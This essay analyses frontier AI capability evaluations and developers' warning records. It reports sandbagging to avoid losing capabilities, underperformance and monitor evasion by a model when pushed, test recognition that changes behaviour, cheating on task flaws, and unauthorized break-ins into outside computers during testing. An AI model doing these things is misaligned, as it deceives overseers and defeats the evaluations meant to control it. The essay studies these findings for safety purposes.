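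A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The remark is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless Kavukcuoglu meant newer work or the frequency of releases. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, so Google DeepMind still appears to use a great deal of AI without a clear overall speedup. Anthropic may simply be further along.

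Skeptics of Anthropic's speedup argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace. That reading was reasonable for the models Anthropic had released, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that it fails once the unreleased models are included, because they continue the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. However, outsiders know least about these models, and a jump followed by somewhat faster progress can still fit the published points.

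Comparisons with other companies give the skeptics some support. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the speedup fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Some acceleration at Anthropic now seems likely, but outsiders can't yet tell whether the company's research has doubled in speed, because most of METR's best evidence is redacted.

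## Why a test can miss what a model can do

A model that completes a task honestly has shown that it can do the task, but a failure is much harder to interpret. Suppose a model fails a task 100 times. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, someone who could try 50 times would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation accounts only for bad luck. It assumes that the testers gave the model good tools and enough time, and that the model performed as well as it could, and any of these assumptions can be wrong.

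### Weak elicitation

To keep costs down, most agent tests cap the number of tokens a model can use, which often stops the model too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' cyber time horizon, at 80% reliability, from about 2 hours to 14. In May, AISI put the longest task in its set at 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, but the increase is still large.

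According to AISI, an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a higher cap. For models released over the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that keeps the same cap from one model to the next may underestimate both what the newest model can do and how fast models are improving.

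In cyber tests, a model's success rate rises by roughly the same amount each time its token budget doubles. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. That increase could take the model across a capability threshold. An average attempt at the larger budget cost only about $10, which a real attacker could easily afford, but testers have to pay for repeated attempts at many tasks.

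Larger token budgets help more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, but they used only 12 of the problems and the gain varied a lot between models. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points.

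Extra attempts help a model more when it gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, letting models answer repeatedly added 25 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't. Hackers usually find out quickly whether an attack has worked, while someone growing cells may wait days. Extra attempts therefore probably add more in cybersecurity than in biology.

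The evidence on whether better tools and prompts improve test results is mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether commercial coding tools would give longer time horizons than METR's simple scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well with both, and GPT-5 did slightly but not significantly worse with the commercial tool. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 hardly changed its result either. PulseAugur's *METR measures post-training enhancements on GPT-4, finding significant capability gains* describes an older METR experiment in which OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's performance as an agent by 26 points, while METR's changes to prompts and tools added little.

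But a scaffold built for a particular job can matter a great deal. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make code run faster, and a 300-fold speedup represents about 40 hours of expert work. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's report that the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, more than double its result with the standard one. A test using only the standard scaffold would therefore have put the model below the 300-fold level.

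AISI's remedy is to test models at several budgets and check whether the score is still rising. If it is, the result is only a lower bound. Developers' policies also promise strong elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one that requires testers to match the resources of the attackers the company is concerned about. The review scored this promise at 75%, partly because the company did not specify those resources.

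### Refusals

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so developers test versions that rarely refuse. An attacker may find a prompt that gets around refusals, or steal the weights and train the refusals away.

Safeguards can lower scores even on harmless tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 is Claude Mythos 5.1 with extra cyber safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that in Anthropic's results Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, although the tasks where it lost points had nothing to do with hacking. The gap would presumably be larger on a test of hacking.

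*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that if developers train away only explicit refusals, the model may instead give worse answers than it is capable of. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly advises developers to check whether a low score reflects a real limit, a refusal or deliberate underperformance.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test, and a model may do it deliberately or because of its training. Researchers study it using models they have limited on purpose. Taylor and colleagues used a method from Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Researchers can use the password to check what such a model can do.

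Taylor and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI turned this into a game. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their ability on at least one test. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that hid its ability and wrongly flagging all three that didn't. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

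Training was much more useful for recovering hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters for a capability test, because the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do, not why it did badly at first. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution.

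The method requires at least one correct solution to the task being tested, because training on a different task did not work. Such a solution may be hard to get for a task that few people can do. The evidence is also limited, since both sandbagging models came from the same open model, and password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to. Detection has not become reliable since then. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work showing that detectors based on a model's internal activity generalize poorly from one type of deception to another.

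Real models have also sandbagged in test scenarios. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 did so to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was. This shows that a frontier model can sandbag when the situation encourages it, but not that GPT-5 hid its abilities in OpenAI's ordinary tests.

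OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that the model could underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI found this in tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors, so the result does not show whether the model would do so on its own. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging by Claude Opus 4.6 in 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Another Claude model graded the transcripts, and researchers checked the suspicious ones and found no explicit cases. The company admitted that sufficiently subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" by such a check. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 later in the year found no cases either.

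Mowshowitz thinks the best defense is to compare a model's dangerous skills with related harmless ones. If a model is excellent at ordinary biology but strangely weak on questions about weapons, testers should find out why. Mowshowitz was similarly suspicious of Opus 4.6 because some of its scores on dangerous tasks had not risen along with its other scores. Such a mismatch is easy to look for, though it can have innocent causes, such as filtered training data.

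### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a smaller problem for a pure ability test than for a test of behavior. Recognizing a test does not give a model a skill it lacks, though it can distort the result if the model also holds back or cheats. In a behavior test, a model might act well only because it has recognized the test.

Models have become quite good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. The researchers treat these scores as an upper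 limit on what models would notice without being asked.

Other researchers measure how often models recognize a test unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects several companies' figures. cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's latest figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, gives rates for a group of models on hazardous tasks.

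| Models and test | Evidence of awareness | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude model, programming problems from SWE-bench Verified | Internal activity | About 26%, compared with under 1% of real conversations |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one alignment test | Statements by the model | About 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, behavior audits | Internal activity that graders linked to a specific choice | 43%, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 |
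| Several models, hazardous robot tasks | Visible reasoning | 19% for single requests, 6% for step-by-step control |

The rows are not comparable because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that this may make the rates at which models mention tests unreliable. When AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but was better at identifying them when asked.

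There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agents' behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

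In the robot tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is weaker evidence, because the tasks that made it suspicious may also have been the most obviously dangerous. In one episode, a model suspected a test, decided that the testers probably wanted it to go ahead, and did so.

Anthropic tested the causal link more directly by suppressing Opus 4.6's internal signals of awareness that it was being tested. Certain kinds of misaligned behavior became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. The model might therefore behave somewhat worse in ordinary use than in tests. But Anthropic also thought it possible that the model recognizes misuse partly by noticing that a situation is artificial, in which case it would also recognize misuse by a real criminal.

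Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested partly explained its low rate of deception, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic still considered the model safe but took the result as an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. Li and colleagues recommend publishing awareness scores next to safety results. cheema wants Anthropic to go further and publish how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, and in which direction. That figure seems more useful, because a model that recognizes every test but behaves the same regardless would not be a problem.

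### Cheating and contamination

Test scores can also be too high. Li and colleagues point out that a model may exploit its knowledge that a task is a test, and cite Claude Opus 4.6's performance on BrowseComp, a test of web research. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that the model had guessed it was taking BrowseComp. Fable 5.2 avoided nearly all the obvious traps in peralice's benchmark but exploited a flaw in a task from an ordinary programming test. A low rate of cheating on traps is therefore weak evidence that a model earned its other scores without cheating.

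Contamination occurs when test questions, or material very close to them, get into a model's training data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's time-horizon chart relied on only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, and that anyone could read descriptions of the tasks in the wider set. A developer could have trained its model on similar work and raised its score more than its general ability. This doesn't show that any developer did so, and METR has since added new tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also mention that newer models may have trained on some of the public FrontierMath problems in their study.

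An inflated score on a dangerous-capability test makes the developer more cautious about that model, but it can also hide the danger of a later one. Developers often judge a new model by comparing it with an older one that they consider safe. If contamination inflated the older model's score, a more capable new model might appear to be no better, and the developer might skip the more thorough tests.

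The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking that test questions have not leaked into training data and comparing results from different kinds of assessment. New or private questions make it harder for a model to answer from memory, and reading transcripts can catch cheating. Larger token budgets help draw out a model's full ability, but they also produce longer transcripts, so cheating takes more work to find.

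### When tests can no longer rule anything out

Once a model passes a test easily, the test can no longer rule out a harder skill, and testers call it saturated. According to the assessment that Mowshowitz quotes, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research by February 2026. In one, it made a language model train 34 times as fast, against a comparison level of 4 times for human work. It still fell short on some tests, scoring just under the 50% threshold on a difficult set of programming problems. The automated biology tests for the higher threshold then in force were also "largely saturated".

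A harder test would help, but writing one takes time, and people must complete very long tasks for comparison. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* mentions less demanding alternatives, such as having AI systems estimate a task's difficulty or studying data from ordinary use. These might show whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

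METR's Chris Painter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said testers had to choose between quick surveys, which are much less precise, and trials that take a lot of time and money. For automated research, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff survey.

Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already" and reported a final count of 0 out of 16.

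Anthropic said that several of the five had contradicted themselves, for instance by also saying that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. It said that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model after reconsidering. Staff also described specific weaknesses, such as poor judgment about priorities and difficulty keeping track of large amounts of code. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was in a "gray zone" and that later models would probably cross the threshold soon.

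Critics thought this kind of judgment was too easy to bend when a company wanted to release a model. Anthropic described following up only with the five respondents who had given worrying answers, which could reduce the number of such answers but not increase it. Mowshowitz suspected that the follow-up had, in effect, reminded people how important it was not to answer yes. He also objected that the survey asked whether replacement was more likely than not. Someone who put the chance at 30% would answer no, even though a 30% chance is far too high to rule the capability out.

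Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, argued that the decision went against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy. He thought keeping the original commitments would probably have required pausing development. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the process "objectively nuts" but had some sympathy for the company, because neither it nor its competitors faced much pressure to do better.

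Asking people about contradictory answers was reasonable, and Anthropic's conclusion was probably right. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model, and METR later judged, on other grounds, that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But a survey of Anthropic's own staff, with a one-sided follow-up, could not establish that conclusion. Mowshowitz asked how many yes answers would have changed the decision. Anthropic could have made the survey harder to skew by setting that number beforehand and having an outsider question all 16 people again.

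## Whether past warnings came in time

Developers test for dangerous capabilities so that they can prepare before any harm is done, and how early they need a warning depends on what they have to prepare. A developer that notices a capability before release can still add filters or limit who gets the model. To prevent theft of the weights, or to stop the model from damaging the company's own systems, it has to notice the capability before staff start using the model. If the right safeguards don't exist yet, it needs to predict the capability before any model has it.

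Safeguards can take a long time to build. In October 2024, Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 protections. Some of the security measures were already in place, but the full set did not take effect until seven months later.

### The dated record

The table lists the best-known cases in which a developer announced that a model had reached a threshold, had triggered an alert, or was too dangerous for a normal release.

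| Model and area | First public warning | Finding | Release | Safeguards at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology | February 24, 2025: Anthropic sees a substantial chance that its next model will need ASL-3 | May 22, 2025: Anthropic cannot clearly rule out that the model needs ASL-3 | May 22, 2025 | ASL-3 in force the same day |
| ChatGPT Agent, biology | February 2025: OpenAI considers its models close to the High level; it repeats the warning in June | July 17, 2025: OpenAI treats the model as High, without definitive evidence | July 17, 2025 | High-level safeguards active at launch |
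| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyberattack | The alert was itself the warning | First half of 2025: model passes the alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level | Public preview from March 2025 | Google DeepMind speeds up its work on safeguards |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, cyberattack | December 10, 2025: OpenAI expects coming models to reach High | February 5, 2026: OpenAI treats the model as High, without definitive evidence | February 5, 2026 | Monitoring, and vetting of users for advanced security work |
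| Claude Mythos Preview, cyberattack | None tied to a threshold | April 7, 2026: model can find and exploit unknown flaws in major systems | April 7, 2026, to selected partners | Restricted access |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattack | August 7, 2026: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | September 1, 2026: model meets Critical | September 3, 2026 | Stronger refusals, monitoring of the model's actions, limited access to its most advanced cyber skills |

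The first public warning came nearly five months before release for ChatGPT Agent, twelve weeks for Opus 4, eight weeks for GPT-5.3 Codex and 27 days for Astra. The companies may have known earlier. The Astra warning also concerned a higher level than the others, so the shorter notice doesn't prove that developers have become worse at forecasting.

### Biology in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave specific warnings about biology before they released the models they were warning about. Anthropic gave its warning when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and was referring to its next model. OpenAI gave its warning in February, in the safety documentation for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. When OpenAI repeated the warning in June, it also described the safeguards and outside testing it was preparing.

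Neither company established at the time that its model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI said it had chosen to apply the safeguards to ChatGPT Agent as a precaution and lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic took almost the same position on Opus 4. Axios later wrote that ChatGPT Agent "did indeed rate" High, which was a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

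Later evidence suggests that the precautions may have come early. In Active Site's laboratory trial that summer, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without it. If that uncertain result is roughly right, Anthropic and OpenAI had safeguards in place before their models could do much for a novice. The companies acted while they were still unsure what the models could do, which is a good way to be safe but is different from detecting the capability when it emerges.

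Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it was needed for the release of Opus 4. On May 14, 2025, the company amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders, so the standard did not require protection against a skilled employee who tried to steal the weights. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and most of the standard did not change, but the narrower scope makes it a little less impressive that the safeguards were ready on time.

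Google DeepMind's alerts come closest to the early warning that the policies describe. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, the company thought a revised model might reach the Critical Capability Level within months and started preparing for that. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, triggered an alert for biological and other weapons, and Google DeepMind said it needed more research to determine the overall risk.

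An alert like this gives a developer time to act before a model becomes dangerous, if the threshold is set correctly. But the public learned about the Gemini 2.5 Pro alert only after the preview had begun, so the first users could not find out beforehand whether the model was close to a dangerous level.

### The first High rating for hacking

OpenAI's December 2025 warning about hacking was less specific than its warnings about biology. The company told Axios that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of cyber capability, but did not say when it expected the first such model or what type it would be. Eight weeks later, it released GPT-5.3 Codex, a model for programming.

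As with ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3 Codex as High as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack. The precaution probably helped, because the company could start work on safeguards without waiting for a test result. OpenAI also said that its staff had used early versions of the model to debug its own training, so the model was doing important work inside the company well before the public rating.

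### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is probably the clearest case of a test result changing a release. Instead of selling the model widely, as it could have, the company gave access to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that the makers and maintainers of important software could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. At least one of them, Mozilla, used the time well, making 271 fixes to Firefox that April.

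Staff saw what the model could do and judged that a normal release would be too dangerous. Anthropic's policy didn't force this decision, because the company has no capability threshold for cyberattack. The staff's judgment is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that thresholds set in advance work.

Mowshowitz also describes the improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equal to several release cycles. A developer that expects steady progress may set its alert only one ordinary step below the threshold, and a jump that large could take a model past both at once.

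The restriction gave defenders roughly two months in which a small group of trusted organizations had the best tool. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest hacking puzzles, and in June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. Two months is enough time to fix many flaws in a browser, but it is not very long for a hospital or water company that has to test every update before installing it.

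### Astra, from suspicion to finding

The Astra case has the most complete public timeline. According to OpenAI, the evidence came from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests in early August. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". It published this conclusion the next day, which is unusually fast in any industry for disclosing a problem with an unreleased product.

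OpenAI was already using Astra internally at that point. With the announcement, it paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements, so some work had been going on without them. OpenAI said on August 18 that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every use of a model with tools. From August 7, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

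The safeguards for this level were not ready in advance. In the same August 18 post, OpenAI wrote that it had spent the previous weeks defining the stronger security requirements and starting to implement them. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold because they did not meet the new standard. A fully prepared developer would have specified the requirements before it had a model that might need them.

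OpenAI was also lucky with the order of events. It had begun to tighten security in July because its models had broken into Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes the controls introduced after that incident and then says that OpenAI suspected the Critical level "soon after". Without the break-in, OpenAI would have had weaker security in August, because its capability tests had not prompted it to act earlier.

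On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. In the system card, OpenAI's final assessment was "we believe that Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold". OpenAI based this finding on working attacks against hardened software, whereas its ratings of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.3 Codex had been precautionary.

Twenty-seven days would have been far too short to build safeguards from nothing. OpenAI could prepare Astra's safeguards in that time because it had been strengthening its cyber protections with each launch since February. It trained Astra to refuse disallowed cyber requests more reliably. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company relies on monitors and account checks to catch the rest. At first, it also gave only a small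 group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber skills.

The release shows how much the meaning of a threshold can change. In December 2025, Axios described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. Nine months later, OpenAI released a Critical model to the public with safeguards it considered sufficient. The framework never banned such a release outright, but readers of the December article could reasonably have expected a Critical finding to keep the model off the market for more than two days.

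### How early the developers noticed

The next table separates the kinds of notice. "No public evidence" means the developer has not published dates that would settle the question.

| Model | Before release | Before internal use | Before the capability existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | No public evidence | Probably, since the warning concerned a future model |
| ChatGPT Agent | Yes | No public evidence | Probably, for the February warning |
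| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No public evidence | No public evidence | Yes, if the alert threshold was low enough |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Yes | Only a general precaution | Possibly |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Partly: early signs led to a 24-hour review | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Partly: some internal work came before the warning, but alignment tests came before wider use | No |

Developers' record of getting warnings in time is good for public release and weaker for internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI have described special checks on Mythos Preview and Astra, respectively, before wider use inside each company. Anthropic reviewed whether Mythos Preview would damage internal systems, but the full extent of the model's hacking skill became clear later. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests and restricted its use for an initial period before giving more staff access to it as a coding agent.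 But some internal work with Astra was already under way when OpenAI first suspected that the model had reached the Critical level.

The two models that developers did not anticipate are also the two for which they had direct evidence of a dangerous capability. This is probably not a coincidence. In biology, nobody can quickly prove that a model has crossed the threshold, so developers act on suspicion and may act early. A working cyberattack resolves much of the doubt about whether a model has crossed the threshold in cybersecurity, but developers only get that evidence once the capability exists.

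### The case that the system worked

Supporters of current practice can point out that in five of the six cases, the developer announced its finding no later than the release. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public can't tell whether this happened. Each of those five releases came with safeguards or restrictions that the developer chose because of the finding. As a precaution, Anthropic also gave up sales of its best model for a time, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the models it monitored.

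Mowshowitz, a critic of the companies, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about what to release and when, given what they knew. He expects a leading developer to find a way around a threshold that a model crosses in an apparently harmless way, but also to take precautions when a model is obviously risky without technically crossing one. On this view, the written thresholds matter less than the fact that people at these companies are looking for dangers and are prepared to act.

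Some developers are preparing for capability levels their models have not reached. OpenAI's next threshold in biology is Critical, which covers help for experts who want to create new threats. The company held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to identify the obstacles such an expert would face. It then built tests from unpublished laboratory results, and the system card reports how far Astra was from the alert level on each. On one test, which involves predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and an alert level of 0.60. If later models close the gap gradually, OpenAI could have warning several releases in advance.

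Anthropic did something similar for automated research. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, even if the model had not crossed the threshold that required one. In February 2026, it concluded that Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold but published the report. Anthropic explained that it had come to rely on assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

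### The case that it did not

Critics can accept every date in the table and still doubt that developers foresaw the dangers. Three of the findings (Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.3 Codex) were precautions that the companies took because their test results were inconclusive. A developer that adds safeguards whenever it is unsure will look well prepared while it can afford them, but this approach becomes much harder to sustain when the next level of safeguards is very expensive or nobody knows how to build it.

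Outside testers have had the same difficulty. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also based this conclusion on the trend from earlier models, weaknesses it had seen in the model's judgment, and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

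The new tests for higher levels may not give good warning either. OpenAI says it found their alert levels difficult to set, and it based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. One of the biology tests it has just retired had an alert level of 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% on it and Astra scored zero, even though Astra was the stronger model in most other ways. Some unfinished versions of the model had also guessed from a variable's name that each question had only one right answer. A developer watching that score would have thought the danger was receding, when the test may have been a bad measure of it.

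A larger problem is that the record contains only the cases that developers noticed and announced. It omits any model that crossed a threshold without anyone finding out. It also omits models from companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, for which the Future of Life Institute found no biological-risk results. So nobody can use the six successes it lists to calculate how often developers miss a dangerous capability.

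According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to someone else's computers in January, but staff did not discover this until August. The scan that found the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed on July 30 had missed a set of transcripts that included this fourth incident. Unaware of the incident, Anthropic had released the finished model in February and kept developing more capable ones.

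The incident happened because someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet, and it did not involve a missed capability threshold. But a successful break-in is about the best evidence of hacking skill a developer could have, and this one went unread in the company's records for seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no further incidents of similar severity, which is fairly reassuring about this type of incident. Staff had come across the missing transcripts while assembling material to share with METR, which suggests that preparing for outside scrutiny can expose problems before outsiders read anything.

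One way to estimate how many capabilities developers have missed would be to retest older models that they rated below a threshold, using better tools and more computation. If many turned out to be above the threshold, the current ratings would deserve much less trust. AISI's finding that larger token budgets greatly increase scores on hacking tests is a reason to expect at least some surprises.

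### Relying on limited capability

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 15. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

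They thought the report fell well short of what Anthropic would need to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also considered its monitoring weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. Such an unfavorable judgment is more credible because the reviewers could have softened it to avoid a veto.

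Their reasoning makes early detection more important. Discovering a new capability somewhat late is less dangerous when a company has strong safeguards, because they limit the damage in the meantime. But if its models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do serious harm, that protection disappears as they improve. The company then has to foresee the change or notice it very soon afterward, and METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic would.

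Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning about a plan without writing any of it down. Such capabilities could help a model carry out a harmful plan without being caught. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might be better at this than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so. He also notes that, by Anthropic's account, many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

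OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors during certain sabotage tasks when testers told it to. These results show that a developer cannot assume its next model will be as easy to monitor as its last. They are not evidence that Astra is trying to hide anything, since it was also less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

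Outside reviews can also come late. METR judged that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research, but it published this view sixteen weeks after the date it referred to. The delay probably did no harm, because METR thought the risk from those models was low, but an early warning should come before the danger. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 in the meantime, and it released Mythos 5.2 later in the month that METR published its view.

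## Slowing or limiting scaling on the strength of measurements

When a warning comes late or safeguards aren't ready, a developer can still gain time by deliberately slowing or limiting the development of more capable models. AI companies now call this pacing. Developers can use measurements to decide when to slow down, how far development may go, and when to speed up again.

### What a pacing rule can limit

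| Rule | What the developer measures | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause until safeguards are ready | Capability, compared with the safeguards in place | Anthropic's original policy | A company that pauses may lose ground to rivals that don't |
| Cap on an input | Computation used for training or research | A limit on the share of chips used to improve models | Better methods get more out of the same chips |
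| Cap on a training measure | Pretraining loss | OpenAI's November 2026 proposal | Misses progress from reinforcement learning |
| Cap on measured capability | Test scores after training | A maximum score on a capability index | Tests saturate, and models may underperform on them |
| Delay before use | Time since training finished | Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview | The developer can train a stronger model in the meantime |

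Rules that a developer can apply early tend to rely on measurements that are poorer indicators of danger. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, and outsiders can estimate the figure from the number of chips. The developer can measure loss during pretraining. But it can measure most dangerous skills only once it has a model to test, and by then its staff may already be using that model.

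Each rule also needs a condition for ending. A delay ends on a set date, and a pause ends when the safeguards are ready. A cap stays until someone decides to raise it, so the people who set it also have to agree on what would justify raising it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build models faster than it could protect them. The pause would last until the safeguards for the next level were ready, which gave the company a commercial reason to build them early. The only broad exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe.

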